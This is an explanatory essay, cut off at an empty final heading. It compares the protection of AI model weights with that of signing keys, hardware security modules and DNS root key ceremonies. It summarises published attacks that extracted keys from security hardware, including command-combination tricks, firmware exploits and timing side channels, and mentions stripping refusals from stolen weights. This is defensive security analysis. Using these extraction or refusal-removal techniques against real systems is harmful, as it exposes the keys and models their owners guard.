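# What thefts of root and signing keys teach about protecting AI model weights

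## Signing keys, certificate authorities and model weights

A signing key is a secret number that a computer uses to make digital signatures that other computers accept as genuine. Whoever holds the key can vouch that a website belongs to a particular bank, or that a software update comes from its maker. A few signing keys have so much authority that whole industries are organised around guarding them, yet intruders have stolen or misused several. Companies that build advanced AI models have a different secret to guard, the model's weights, which are the numbers learned in training that determine what the model can do.

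In its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel of officials and industry experts, described signing keys as the cryptographic equivalent of "crown jewels" for any cloud provider. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, likewise wrote in a study of how to protect model weights that a thief who obtained them would have the crown jewels of an AI organisation's work and could abuse them almost without restriction.

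Comparing signing keys and model weights to crown jewels captures their value but is misleading about theft, because a thief can copy them and leave the originals in place. The owner may not notice for years. When the Cyber Safety Review Board finished its work in March 2024, Microsoft still did not know how or when intruders linked to the Chinese state had obtained the key that let them read email at 22 organisations.

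### Signatures and certificates

A digital signature depends on two numbers that a computer generates together, a private key and a public key. The owner keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to anyone who wants it. To sign a message, the owner's computer runs it through a hash function, which condenses any message into a short, fixed-length string, and then combines that string with the private key to produce the signature. The verifier (the software or party that decides whether to accept a signature) hashes the message again and uses the public key to check that the signature matches the result.

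In RSA, one widely used signing method, a toy public key might be the pair 33 and 3, with 7 as the private key. Suppose the hash of the message is 4. The owner raises 4 to the 7th power, which gives 16,384, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16, as the signature. The verifier raises 16 to the 3rd power, which gives 4,096, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, which matches the hash. Anyone can do the verifier's calculation, but signing requires the 7. An attacker could work out the 7 by splitting 33 into 3 times 11, which is easy with a number this small. Real RSA keys replace the 33 with a number of more than 600 digits, and nobody has shown a practical way to split one with today's computers.

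A valid signature proves that the message has not changed since it was signed and that the signer had the private key. Anyone who steals the key can produce signatures that verification cannot distinguish from the rightful owner's.

An impostor could publish a public key and claim that it belongs to a bank. To guard against this, a certificate authority (CA) issues certificates, which are signed statements that a given public key belongs to a given name. *Recommendation for Key Management* (Barker and Barker, 2025), draft guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes the process. The applicant generates a key pair and keeps the private key. A registration authority checks the applicant's identity. The CA then puts the applicant's name and public key into a certificate and signs it with the CA's private key. Anyone who receives a signed message from the applicant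 first checks the certificate with the CA's public key, then checks the message with the public key in the certificate.

Under this arrangement, a verifier needs to know a handful of CA keys in advance instead of a key for every website, but this also concentrates the danger in those keys. Barker and Barker point out that someone who obtains a CA's private key can create fraudulent certificates and fraudulent revocation lists, which are the published lists of certificates that verifiers should stop accepting.

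### A chain from root to website

CAs arrange their keys in layers. At the top is a root key, from which all the other keys in the chain derive their authority. The root key signs certificates for intermediate keys, and the intermediates sign certificates for websites. Let's Encrypt, a CA that issues website certificates free of charge, publishes its whole hierarchy. In August 2026 a site such as example.org, with an RSA key and a certificate from this CA, might have had the following chain, in which each arrow runs from the signer to the thing signed:

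example.org ← YR1 ← Root YR ← ISRG Root X1

A visitor's browser already holds the public key of ISRG Root X1, because the browser's makers put it in the trust store, the list of roots that the software accepts. The website sends the other certificates, and the browser works down the chain:

1. With the public key of ISRG Root X1, it checks the signature on Root YR's certificate.
2. With the public key of Root YR, it checks the signature on YR1's certificate.
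3. With the public key of YR1, it checks the signature on example.org's certificate.
4. With the public key of example.org, it checks that the server at the other end holds the matching private key.

The ISRG Root X1 certificate is signed with its own key, not by a higher authority. It is trusted because browser and operating-system makers choose to list it. Let's Encrypt gives June 2030 as the end of the root's life but calls the date approximate, because those makers can drop a root earlier or keep it longer.

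Root YR is in the middle of the chain because it is new. Let's Encrypt's *New "Y" Root and Intermediate Hierarchy* announced two new roots and six new intermediates. Staff had created them in a signing ceremony, a scripted and witnessed procedure in which several people together activate an offline key. The new roots were not yet in trust stores in August 2026, so a chain that ended at Root YR would have failed in the major browsers. Browsers can accept the longer chain because the older root, which they already trust, has signed Root YR.

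The layers also limit the damage from a theft. Let's Encrypt keeps its root keys offline and issues website certificates from the intermediates, which its servers must be able to reach all day. If a thief took YR1's key, the CA could switch to another intermediate (it keeps a spare, YR3, ready to issue at short notice) and browsers could stop accepting YR1. Losing a root key to a thief would be far worse. Barker and Barker note that everyone who relies on a compromised root must obtain and install a new one, usually through physical procedures so expensive that elaborate precautions beforehand may be justified. Let's Encrypt says a CA is best thought of as a key and a name. Because the name is public, anyone who has the key can impersonate the CA.

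Login systems rely on signatures too, as web certificates do. When a user logs in to an online mail service, the provider's identity system issues a token, which is a signed statement that the user has logged in. The mail server then checks the token's signature instead of asking for a password each time. A thief with the signing key can therefore forge tokens for any user. The Cyber Safety Review Board wrote that such an adversary "can grant itself permission" to reach any information or system within the key's domain.

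### Signing keys, decryption keys and seeds

Organisations guard other secrets the way they guard signing keys, and the harm from a theft depends on what the secret does.

A thief with a stolen signing key can forge signatures, but new forgeries stop working once verifiers stop accepting the key. Signatures made before the theft can keep some of their value. Barker and Barker give the example of a message that arrives on day 1, signed with a key that is found on day 15 to have been compromised. The recipient may still rely on the message because it has held it safely since before the compromise.

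A decryption key turns encrypted information back into readable form, so a thief who steals one can read new messages as well as any encrypted messages they recorded years ago. Replacing the key protects only what the owner encrypts from then on. Barker and Barker suggest using a private signing key for one to three years and then destroying it, but an owner may have to keep a decryption key much longer to read old files. This conflict is one of their reasons for advising against using a single key pair for both signing and decryption.

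A seed is a secret shared by a server and a login token, which here means a small device rather than the signed statement described above. The device and the server each compute the same short one-time code from the seed. The user types in the code shown on the device, and the server checks that the two codes match. To do this, the server must hold the seed itself, whereas the verifier of a signature needs only a public key. An attacker can therefore steal a seed from the server. In 2011, intruders stole seeds from the security company RSA, whose SecurID tokens had tens of millions of users at the time, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board.

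Owners can keep any of these secrets in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that stores keys and uses them internally. A server sends the HSM a hash and gets back a signature, and the private key never leaves the device in readable form. Engineers call such a key non-exportable. Barker and Barker recommend that owners keep readable keys only in physically protected "containers" such as HSMs, and that no human be able to view the keys.

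### Model weights and inference

A large language model consists of an architecture, which is a fixed arrangement of arithmetic operations, and weights, which are the numbers those operations use. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the model's outputs are good. Running the finished model is called inference. The software splits a user's text into tokens (here meaning fragments of text, about four for every three words), converts them to numbers, and uses the weights to calculate a score for each possible next token. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process, so each new token requires another pass through the weights.

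RAND argues for guarding the weights above everything else because they combine all the expensive ingredients of a model. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A rival who wanted to reproduce such weights from scratch would need the computing power, the data and the methods. A thief with a copy needs only the architecture and enough computing power for inference, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. An engineer could memorize the architecture, and the thief might be able to infer it from the structure of the weights anyway. These figures are from 2024, and a thief would still need machines able to hold a model that may run to terabytes, but running the weights costs far less than making them.

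The company's account checks, usage limits and monitoring don't apply to a stolen copy of the weights, because they are part of the service the company builds around the model. A tendency to refuse certain requests may be part of the weights, but anyone who has them can remove it with further training.

RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. None of this applies to developers who publish their weights on purpose, because guarding one copy of a public file achieves nothing.

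### Possession and use

Possession means holding a copy of the secret, while use means getting the guarded system to apply it on one's behalf. An HSM defends against possession but does much less against use. An intruder inside a CA's network might send certificates to the HSM for signing and leave with valid signatures without ever seeing the key. This use ends when the CA removes the intruder, although the signatures already made keep working until they expire or verifiers start rejecting them. An intruder who possesses the key can sign on a private machine at any time, and the owner's signing system keeps no record of it. The intruders who read Microsoft customers' email in 2023 possessed the key, whenever they obtained it. The Cyber Safety Review Board reported that Microsoft's investigators found tokens that carried a genuine Microsoft signature but that Microsoft's identity system had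 never issued.

Companies can sell the use of an AI model without giving customers its weights. Customers send text to the model through an application programming interface (API), a channel for requests from other software, and receive text back. RAND observed that most work with weights does not require free access to read them in full, so a company can place them behind what RAND called copy-resistant interfaces. In principle, this lets people use the weights without being able to copy them, as an HSM does for a key. A company can log customers' requests and limit or cut off customers who misuse the service, but it can't do any of this to someone who has a copy of the weights.

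The separation is less complete for weights, though. An observer can't work out the private key of a sound signing system from its signatures, however many they collect. But a model's outputs carry information about the model, and RAND lists two attacks that exploit this: model extraction, which tries to reconstruct the model from its responses, and distillation, which trains another model to imitate it. In 2024 it was unclear how well such attacks work. Most of the experts RAND consulted agreed that there was substantial uncertainty about attacks specific to AI.

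### Four questions to ask of a secret

Secrets as different as a root key and a set of model weights can be compared by asking where the owner keeps them, how often the owner uses them, who notices when somebody misuses them, and whether anyone can cancel them.

Whether a secret can be kept offline depends heavily on how often it is used. A root key can stay offline because its owner seldom needs it, while an intermediate key that signs certificates all day cannot. Weights that serve the public cannot stay offline either, because every request uses them and, as RAND assumes, customers expect the service to be online nearly all the time.

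Barker and Barker write that the worst kind of compromise is an undetected one. Microsoft did not detect the misuse of its key. The US State Department, a customer, noticed unusual access to its mailboxes on 15 June 2023 and alerted the company the next day. The department could see this access because the intruders had to present their forged tokens to Microsoft's mail servers, which logged it.

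The intruders also depended on Microsoft's servers to accept their forged tokens, so Microsoft could cut off their access by invalidating the key. It did so on 24 June, and almost at once saw the intruders turn to phishing to try to get back into the mailboxes, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board. A thief can run stolen weights on their own hardware without the owner's servers, so the owner cannot cancel them this way.

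## How hardware security modules hold a key, and how they have been broken

A hardware security module (HSM) is usually a card inside a server or a separate box on the network. Banks were early buyers, and in the late 1970s they began to compute customers' cash-machine PINs from account numbers and a secret key. Bond and Anderson (2001) recount in *API-Level Attacks on Embedded Systems* that ordinary access controls seemed too weak to keep such a key from the banks' own programmers. HSM designers therefore usually assume that an attacker may control the computer sending commands to the module.

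### From key generation to backup

To create a signing key, a company's server sends the HSM a command. The module draws random numbers from its own generator, computes the key pair and returns the public key. For the private key, the server gets only a handle, a reference number to use in later commands. The server can have the module sign a hash with key 12, but no command should return key 12 itself.

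Many HSMs take commands in a standard form called PKCS#11. The standard dates from 1995, and its specification runs to well over 400 pages, according to *Adaptive Exploit Generation against Security Devices and Security APIs* (2024). Each key in a PKCS#11 device has attributes, settings that control whether it can sign, decrypt data or encrypt other keys. Two of these attributes protect the key's secrecy. A device must never reveal a "sensitive" key in readable form, and must never release an "unextractable" key at all, even encrypted (Clulow, *On the Security of PKCS #11*, 2003).

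The HSM also checks who is sending the commands. PKCS#11 has ordinary users, who log in with a PIN and can then use the keys, and security officers, who manage the users but can't use the keys themselves. A dishonest security officer can get around this separation by creating a new user with a PIN they choose. Clulow notes that the standard does not directly require a second person to approve such a step, but an HSM can add that protection itself. Anderson, Bond and colleagues (2005) write in *Cryptographic processors* that modules can require two people to activate a certificate authority's most valuable keys, and can keep signed logs of what those people do.

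A key that exists in only one module is lost if that module fails. HSMs therefore have a command that wraps a key for export, encrypting it with another key, the wrapping key, before it leaves the module. A second module with the same wrapping key can unwrap the backup internally. Wrapping also saves memory, so some early modules held only a few master keys and left the rest outside the device in encrypted form.

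The wrapping key has to reach the second module, but the two modules don't yet share a key that could encrypt it. Clayton and Bond (2002), in *Experience Using a Low-Cost FPGA Design to Crack DES Keys*, describe how banks split the wrapping key into three parts and give each part to a different courier. At the other end, three security officers each type in one part, and the module combines them with exclusive-or (XOR), which compares two strings of bits and writes 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ. For example, 1010, 0110 and 0011 combine to give 1111. Anyone who has only two of the parts knows nothing about the key, because the missing part could make it any value. Some manufacturers instead add their own commands for cloning keys from one module to another.

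*Extracting a 3DES key from an IBM 4758*, a set of University of Cambridge web pages by Clayton and Bond from 2001, describes how physical protection developed through a series of attacks and repairs. The first modules were little more than microprocessors in metal boxes. Opening the lid cut the power, which wiped the keys from memory. An attacker could drill through the lid instead, so manufacturers added light and tilt sensors, and later set the electronics in a block of epoxy resin. Attackers found that they could scrape the resin away with a knife and attach a probe. Anderson and colleagues write that a technician who came to replace a module's battery could disable the tamper circuit on one visit and collect the keys on the next.

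The IBM 4758, a card that banks used to protect cash-machine networks, had a much better design. A plastic sheet with four overlapping zigzag conducting patterns surrounded its electronics, so cutting through it was likely to break a circuit and make the device erase its keys. The device also erased its keys if a sensor found that the card was too cold, because memory chilled below -20°C can hold its contents for many minutes without power. Another sensor detected X-rays. The 4758 was the first such device to reach the highest level of FIPS 140, the US government standard for these modules. In November 2001 the Cambridge pages reported no known physical attack on it, but by then Clayton and Bond could extract its keys by sending it commands.

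### Legitimate commands in harmful combinations

Anderson and colleagues point out that better hardware can greatly reduce attacks that require unsupervised access to the device. It does not stop an attacker who sends permitted commands in an order the designers did not expect.

Bond and Anderson found a simple attack that required only the ability to send ordinary commands to the Visa Security Module, a 1980s device that protected PINs as they passed between banks. To set up a cash machine, a programmer at the bank would ask the module for two key parts. The module printed each part for a courier and gave the programmer an encrypted copy. The programmer then sent both encrypted copies back, and the module combined them with XOR to make the cash machine's key. But the programmer could send the same encrypted part twice. Any string XORed with itself gives all zeros, so the programmer would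 know the resulting key without having seen either part. Another command encrypted the bank's PIN key with a cash machine's key, so that the machine could check PINs when the network was down. The programmer could run that command with the all-zero key, decrypt the result on a private computer to get the PIN key, and then work out any customer's PIN.

The IBM 4758 took more work. Its banking software used DES, a cipher from the 1970s with 2^56 possible keys, and triple DES, which applies DES three times with a key made of two halves. Clayton and Bond bought no special equipment beyond a $995 circuit board (the manufacturer in fact gave them theirs), which tested 33 million DES keys a second. At that rate, finding one particular DES key would take 34.6 years on average, and a triple-DES key would be far out of reach. They got around this by combining three weaknesses:

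1. The software let them XOR chosen numbers into an unknown key. They made 16,384 related keys this way and had the module encrypt the same test pattern with each. Finding any one of these keys would reveal all the others, and the board had an even chance of finding one within 25.4 hours.
2. For compatibility with older systems, the software allowed triple-DES keys with two identical halves, which are only as strong as single DES. It also let users swap halves between keys. The researchers could therefore build a triple-DES key with two different halves from keys that were weak enough to crack.
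3. They told the module to export its valuable keys wrapped with the key they had built. Once they had cracked that key, they could unwrap everything.

The banks required several officers to each enter part of a key, but this did not prevent the attack, because one officer with permission to combine key parts could carry it out alone. The attacker needed insider access to the device for about 20 minutes, then roughly two days of key searching elsewhere. Clayton and Bond later estimated that the data could be collected in a single 10-minute session. The attack extracted the module's DES and triple-DES keys in full, without any tampering that its sensors could detect.

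IBM released corrected software in February 2002. That month, Arnold (2002) wrote from IBM to a security mailing list that nobody had reported a real attack on a 4758 by this method. According to the University of Cambridge pages, the new release also had settings that switched the corrections off, for customers who wanted to upgrade for reasons other than security.

Clulow moved the question from particular banking products to the PKCS#11 standard. His plainest attack, which later researchers call wrap-then-decrypt, uses two commands that are each harmless alone. Suppose that the secret key is 471, and that the wrapping key tells the device to add 5 to each digit and ignore any tens. (Real encryption is far stronger, but the strength makes no difference here.)

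1. The attacker asks the device to wrap the secret key. The device adds 5 to each digit and returns 926, which is useless to anyone who doesn't have the wrapping key.
2. The attacker sends 926 back and asks the device to decrypt it as ordinary data, using the same wrapping key. The device subtracts 5 from each digit and returns 471.

The attack works because the same key is allowed both to wrap keys and to decrypt data, and the device cannot distinguish a wrapped key from an encrypted document. The attacker needs a logged-in session, either as a legitimate user or by breaking into one. The device must also allow the secret key to be exported.

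According to Clulow, forbidding any key from having permission both to wrap and to decrypt is only a partial solution. Under the standard, a wrapped key carried no record of what it was for, so an attacker could import the same key twice, once with each permission. Fixing that required a new format for wrapped keys, which reduced compatibility with devices already in use. The ban also has to cover keys created later. *Adaptive Exploit Generation* describes software that searches for such attacks automatically. In one experiment, the software generated a new key with both permissions and used it instead of the key the researchers had set up for it to exploit.

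Marking a key as unextractable prevents wrap-then-decrypt, but another of Clulow's attacks still works. PKCS#11 includes a command that makes a new key by XORing chosen data into an old one. As with the 4758, an attacker could use it to create 65,536 related versions of a DES key and search for all of them together, which cuts the average search to about 2^39 attempts. This contradicts the claim by the standard's designers that someone who hijacked a session could not compromise unextractable keys.

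Seven years later, Bortolozzo, Centenaro and colleagues (2010), in *Attacking and Fixing PKCS#11 Security Tokens*, checked how much of this applied to products on sale. They built a program called Tookan, which probes a device to learn which commands it accepts, models it, searches the model for attacks, and tries any it finds on the real device. Of the 17 devices they tested, 9 were vulnerable, and the other 8 had severely restricted functions. According to the project's web page, every device that could wrap sensitive keys was open to attack, and the rest escaped attack only because they lacked that function. Some devices simply returned the value of a sensitive key when a program requested it. These were USB tokens and smartcards rather than full-size HSMs, so the failure rate doesn't carry over directly to the modules in a data centre, although many of those use the same command set.

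### A remote takeover through the firmware

In the attacks described so far, the devices mostly ran their software as written. But an HSM's software can also have bugs, like any other computer's. Outsiders rarely look for these bugs because HSMs are expensive and their owners keep them in secure rooms.

Ledger's *Everybody be Cool, This is a Robbery!* (2019) describes one such search. Ledger makes devices for storing cryptocurrency keys, and its security team, the Donjon, examined an HSM card from a major vendor that Ledger did not name. In *Entrust response to SSTIC HSM security vulnerability*, written for a rival manufacturer, Surdhar (2019) said that Thales/Gemalto had disclosed working with Ledger.

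The researchers assumed that an attacker had already taken over the server containing the card but had no password for the card. This HSM let customers write their own modules to run inside it, and the team used that feature to install debugging tools and study how the card worked. They then took the PKCS#11 commands that the card accepted before login, changed bytes in them at random and watched for crashes. They found about 14 memory corruption bugs. One was in the code that reads in a saved hash calculation, which could mistake one type of data for another. Exploiting it let the researchers run their own code on the card.

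They used that code to make the card's login check accept an administrator without valid credentials, which let them load a malicious module. The card encrypted its sensitive data with a single key held in one of its components. Once they controlled the card, they could read that key, copy the whole memory and decrypt every secret offline. A separate flaw let them bypass the signature check on firmware updates and install a backdoor that survived later updates. The backdoor could also make the random number generator predictable, so the attacker would know keys the owner had not yet created.

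Schneier (2019), in *Hacking Hardware Security Modules*, notes that Ledger's researchers needed developer tools to find the bugs, but an attacker would not need them to exploit the bugs. The attack extracted all the keys without anyone touching the hardware. The vendor fixed the flaws. Ledger cautions that its study covered one product and that security may differ greatly between vendors, and even between models from the same vendor.

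### Keys that were weak when the chip made them

When a device generates a key internally, no other computer ever has a copy, but the owner has to trust a process they cannot inspect. In October 2017, a team led from Masaryk University in the Czech Republic published ROCA, an attack on RSA keys generated inside chips from the German company Infineon.

The security of an RSA key depends on two secret prime numbers, like the 3 and 11 behind the toy key of 33 in the previous section. A good generator picks them almost freely. Infineon's software saved time by using only primes of a particular form:

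p = k × M + (65537^a mod M)

M is a known number, the product of many small primes, and only k and a are random. For a common size of RSA key, M is nearly as long as p, so this formula leaves an attacker far fewer primes to consider. The team could recognise an affected public key almost instantly. They estimated that recovering a 2048-bit private key from it would take at most about 140 processor-years, which cost tens of thousands of dollars to rent.

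ROCA let an attacker compute a private key from the public key alone, without access to the chip and without the private key ever leaving it. About 750,000 Estonian identity cards, which people used to sign documents and log in to public services, had affected chips. In November 2017 Estonia suspended the cards' certificates and had holders switch to keys of a different type. Keys that owners had generated elsewhere and loaded into Infineon chips were safe from ROCA, although that method is normally less secure.

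### Timing, power and electromagnetic signals

A device can also leak a key through side channels, such as the time it takes to calculate, the electricity it draws or the electromagnetic signals it gives off. Anderson and colleagues trace the industry's alarm to Paul Kocher, who showed in the mid-1990s that the time a device takes to sign can reveal its private key. In 1998 he published a way to extract keys by measuring power consumption, which worked on most smartcards then on the market, even for attackers without detailed knowledge of the cards' software.

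Several recent attacks involve ECDSA, a common signing method that needs a fresh secret number, k, for every signature. The published signature contains two numbers, r and s. If h is the hash of the message and d is the private key, then s × k and h + r × d leave the same remainder when divided by a known number n. In a toy case, n is 23, h is 7, r is 3 and s is 13. An attacker who learns that k was 5 multiplies 13 by 5 to get 65 and subtracts 7 to get 58, which leaves a remainder of 12 when divided by 23. Three times d must leave the same remainder, so d is 4. In practice, an attacker can calculate d from partial information about the k values behind enough signatures.

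In 2019 two teams found devices that signed slightly faster when k, the secret number generated for each signature, began with zeros. Their attacks, TPM-FAIL and Minerva, recovered full private keys by requesting signatures and timing them. TPM-FAIL targeted trusted platform modules, the components that hold keys in personal computers. Software on the same machine could recover a key from Intel's version in 4 to 20 minutes, and the attack also recovered a key from a server over a fast network in about five hours. Minerva recovered a smartcard's key after timing about 2,100 signatures.

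The EUCLEAK attack, which Thomas Roche of the French company NinjaLab published in September 2024, needed physical access. The time taken by one step in Infineon's ECDSA software depended on a secret value, and Roche measured that time by holding an electromagnetic probe close to the chip. His targets included the YubiKey 5, a small USB device for logging in to websites. An attacker would have to take the device, open it and record signals for a few minutes, but could calculate the key later. The flaw had gone unnoticed for about 14 years, through dozens of security certifications.

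The researchers demonstrated these three attacks on small components rather than full-size HSMs. A larger module can better limit power and electromagnetic leakage. Anderson and colleagues note that it has room for components that filter signals out of its power supply, and that its internal power source lets it monitor its tamper barrier constantly. A smartcard is off most of the time, so an attacker can work on it undisturbed. But filters don't hide how long a command takes, which a remote attacker can measure on any device.

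### Physical access to an HSM appliance in 2025

Testers still find physical weaknesses in large modules. In August 2025 the manufacturer Entrust published an advisory about its nShield Connect, a server with an HSM card inside. Testers had used a USB port on the front panel to get into the server. Entrust's *Understanding the nShield Connect Appliance Security Advisory, published August 28, 2025* (2025) says that they did not reach the card or its keys, that the attack required hands-on access and time, and that customers had reported no real attacks.

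This is the manufacturer's own account, and public vulnerability records from December 2025 are less reassuring. MITRE's *CVE-2025-59693* (2025) records that an attacker could get past the tamper label, open the case without leaving evidence and reach a debugging connector. According to GitHub's *GHSA-h78c-68qv-3qg9* (2025), the attacker would remove the label and all the screws without damaging them, so an owner who checked only the label could miss the intrusion. Even if the keys stayed in the card, the intruder could be in a similar position to Ledger's researchers in 2019, who started with control of the computer around the card.

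### The cost of each added command

The attacks on the Visa module, the 4758 and PKCS#11 devices all depended on commands added for good reasons. Bond and Anderson counted about 150 commands in the 4758's banking software, which had to work with two older generations of equipment and support new services. They concluded that this natural growth in functions is one of the great enemies of security, because designers can no longer check how each command interacts with all the others.

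Anderson and colleagues describe a bank that made its hardware security module insecure by adding one command. The bank wanted to renumber its accounts, but it calculated PINs from account numbers and did not want to send every customer a new one. For customers who had chosen their own PINs, it stored an offset, which was the difference between the chosen PIN and the calculated one. The bank commissioned a command that took an old account number, a new account number and an offset, and returned a new offset that kept the customer's PIN the same. The designers warned that the command was dangerous and should be removed after the conversion, but the bank forgot to remove it. A year or so later, a programmer noticed that if he entered his own account number as the new one, the module would return the difference between any customer's PIN and his own. He could then work out that customer's PIN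 without extracting a key from the module.

A module with few commands can still be broken if one of them leaks information about a key. Bond and Anderson also tested a module from Prism that had only about 25 standard commands. Any user could repeatedly XOR new parts into the module's master key and see a test value after each one, which was enough to extract the key. *Efficient Padding Oracle Attacks* (2012) describes attacks on keys on PKCS#11 devices that use a single function, usually the one that imports wrapped keys. The attacker sends the device many altered ciphertexts and learns a little from whether it accepts each one.

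Owners need some way to back up keys and move them to new equipment, so they can't delete every risky command, but they can restrict how those commands are used. Bortolozzo and colleagues produced a secure PKCS#11 configuration that still allowed wrapping and required no new cryptography. *A Formally Verified Configuration for Hardware Security Modules in the Cloud* (2021) proposed another and used automated proof software to check its security properties. Such proofs cover only the rules for commands, so they would not have caught Ledger's memory bugs, Infineon's weak primes or a leak through timing.

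An attacker who cannot touch an HSM has to attack it mainly through its commands. A smaller set of commands has fewer combinations to check and less code that might contain bugs, so keeping the set small is the best general protection an HSM has against remote theft of its keys. It protects much less against misuse of those keys, because a signing HSM has to keep its signing command.

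## Offline root keys and signing ceremonies

An HSM will sign for anyone who can log in and send it commands, so owners of root keys keep their HSMs switched off and locked in a safe for most of the year. This is practical because the root key signs only a few other keys, and connected machines use those for everyday signing.

The best-documented example is the key at the top of the domain name system (DNS), the directory that turns names such as example.org into the numerical addresses computers use. To look up a name, a computer asks a resolver, a server that an internet provider usually runs. The resolver starts from the root zone, a short file that lists the servers for .org, .com and every other ending. Resolvers originally had no way to check that an answer was genuine, so a forger could send web users or email to the wrong machine. An extension called DNSSEC adds signatures that resolvers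 can check, and the root zone has had them since 2010. A resolver that checks them already has the root's public key, as a browser already has the public keys of root CAs.

Two organisations share the signing. The US company Verisign holds the zone-signing key (ZSK) and signs the root zone every day, as Wessels (2025) explained in *Root Zone DNSSEC Operational Update*. ICANN, the non-profit body that coordinates internet names, holds the key-signing key (KSK) through an affiliate that works under the older name IANA. The KSK signs only the list of the zone's public keys, which lets resolvers verify that Verisign's ZSK is genuine. That list changes on a schedule known months ahead, so IANA can sign it in batches, usually four times a year.

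### The 57th ceremony

The 57th signing ceremony took place in April 2025 on the east coast of the United States. Its purpose was to sign the ZSKs for the third quarter of that year, according to IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies*.

IANA normally alternates ceremonies between two sites, one in El Segundo, California, and a complete replica in Culpeper, Virginia. Each site has two safes. An officer from an earlier ceremony explained in APNIC's *Drilling for the KSK* (2020) that one safe holds a laptop and the HSMs, and the other holds safe-deposit boxes containing the smartcards that activate the HSMs. A different person controls access to each element, so nobody can assemble a working set alone.

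Each site has seven crypto officers, who hold the keys to the boxes and travel from all over the world to attend. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires at least three of the seven to activate an HSM, and none may be affiliated with ICANN, its affiliate or Verisign. Four attended the 57th ceremony, according to one of them in LACNIC's *DNS Root Key Signing*.

Staff follow a script that IANA publishes along with a link to a live video stream. Schneier (2020) notes in *DNSSEC Keysigning Ceremony Postponed Because of Locked Safe* that everyone in the room checks each step. Once the safes are open and the equipment is set up, the officers' cards go into the HSM one at a time. The policy sets every smartcard's PIN to 11223344 in a public document, so the PIN adds no secrecy. The protection comes from the safes, the boxes and the people watching. At least three officers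 must stay while the HSM is active.

Verisign has by then sent a request containing its public keys for the coming quarter. Staff must confirm that the request is genuine, either through a proof that links it to the previous set of keys or by having a recognised Verisign representative vouch for it separately. The HSM then signs the lists of keys. Each signature is valid for at most 21 days, so a quarter of about 90 days needs at least five signatures with staggered dates. In April 2025 IANA was also preparing to replace the KSK itself and, according to the LACNIC account, needed to generate different scenarios, including one in which it had to withdraw the new key.

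After the signing, staff deactivate the HSM, seal the equipment and cards in signed, numbered, tamper-evident bags, and return the bags to the safes. The ceremony takes a few hours. Verisign then publishes the signatures on their scheduled dates, and nobody needs the KSK until the next ceremony.

### Splitting a secret so that any m of n people can recover it

An HSM can enforce the three-officer rule by staying locked until three officers present their cards. Backups need a different method because they must work even if the HSMs are destroyed. IANA encrypts its backup copies of the KSK with a master key, and its policy requires splitting that master key into seven shares, any five of which can rebuild it. Seven more people from outside the organisations involved hold the shares.

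The XOR method that banks use for couriers would not work here, because losing one part would make the key unrecoverable. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a scheme that lets whoever splits a key choose how many shares are needed to rebuild it. IANA's policy does not name the scheme it uses, but Shamir's is the standard one.

Suppose that the secret is 5 and that any two of three holders should be able to recover it. The owner picks a random number, here 3, and gives holder number x the value of 5 + 3x, divided by 11, keeping only the remainder:

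- Holder 1 gets 8.
- Holder 2 gets 0, because 5 + 6 is 11.
- Holder 3 gets 3, because 5 + 9 is 14.

If holders 2 and 3 meet, their shares of 0 and 3 show them that each step from one holder to the next adds 3. The secret is the value for "holder 0", two steps back from holder 2, so they subtract 6 from 0 to get −6, then add 11 to get 5.

Holder 3 alone learns nothing about the secret, because every possible secret would have produced the same share with some random number. A secret of 6, for example, would have produced it with a random number of 10.

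The scheme works because two points determine a straight line. To require three holders, the owner adds a second random number multiplied by x², which turns the line into a curve that takes three points to determine. Requiring five holders takes four random numbers. Real systems use a far larger number than 11.

Requiring more shares to rebuild the master key makes a conspiracy harder but losses more dangerous. With a threshold of five out of seven, IANA can lose two shares and still rebuild the key. If it lost three, it would have to make new shares from a working HSM, which still contains the master key. Each holder must prove every year that they still have their share. Five dishonest holders could rebuild the master key, but to get the KSK they would also need one of its encrypted copies, which stay in the safes.

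Those copies are most exposed when a new key travels from one site to the other. Staff in trusted roles carry them in sealed bags, and if the chain of custody for any copy breaks, IANA must treat the key as compromised and never put it into service. IANA can follow such a strict rule because it generates a key long before anyone relies on it.

### A jammed safe and other failures

Locking a key away carries the risk that its owner can't reach it. On 11 February 2020, the day before the 40th ceremony, technicians in El Segundo were replacing the locks on both safes because the manufacturer was discontinuing the old model. They replaced the first lock without trouble, but the old lock on the second safe failed and the door would not open.

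IANA postponed the ceremony, and Davies (2020), in *Rescheduling Root KSK Ceremony 40*, raised the possibility of moving it to Virginia. According to the officer's account in *Drilling for the KSK*, a locksmith drilled into the safe, as the manufacturer recommends. The work took two days instead of the expected few hours. Three officers, the minimum required, were able to change their travel plans and stay. They held the ceremony on the evening of 15 February, three days late. Internet users noticed nothing, because each ceremony produces signatures for a quarter that is still weeks away.

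Two months later, the pandemic created a harder problem: officers could not travel. IANA's options in March 2020 included having officers send in the keys to their boxes or drilling the boxes open. Myasoedov (2020) objected on a mailing list that using the credentials without the officers present would "shatter confidence" in the arrangement. IANA went ahead with having officers send in their keys. Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* (2020) reported that four officers had done so and that staff would stand in for them. IANA also moved the ceremony from Virginia to California, where its staff were based.

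For that ceremony, ICANN's people controlled both the safes and the officers' cards. Outsiders had to agree but no longer had to take part, so anyone who wanted assurance about what happened in the room had to rely on the recording and the auditors. In April 2020 IANA also changed its policy so that in an emergency it could make signatures further in advance than usual. This reduced the need to meet, but IANA had to store and guard the extra signatures until they were due.

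The hardware caused a third delay. In April 2023 IANA announced that the manufacturer of its Keyper HSMs was leaving the business, according to a statement that a user copied into the forum thread *DNS Security and Key Ceremonies*. The Keyper could not export a private key in a form that another vendor's device could import, a limit that protects keys from thieves but also tied IANA to one supplier. IANA still generated the next KSK in these modules and had imported it at the second site by July. It then had to start again with HSMs from the French company Thales, in which it generated a replacement, KSK-2024, in April 2024.

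### The key changes of 2018 and 2026

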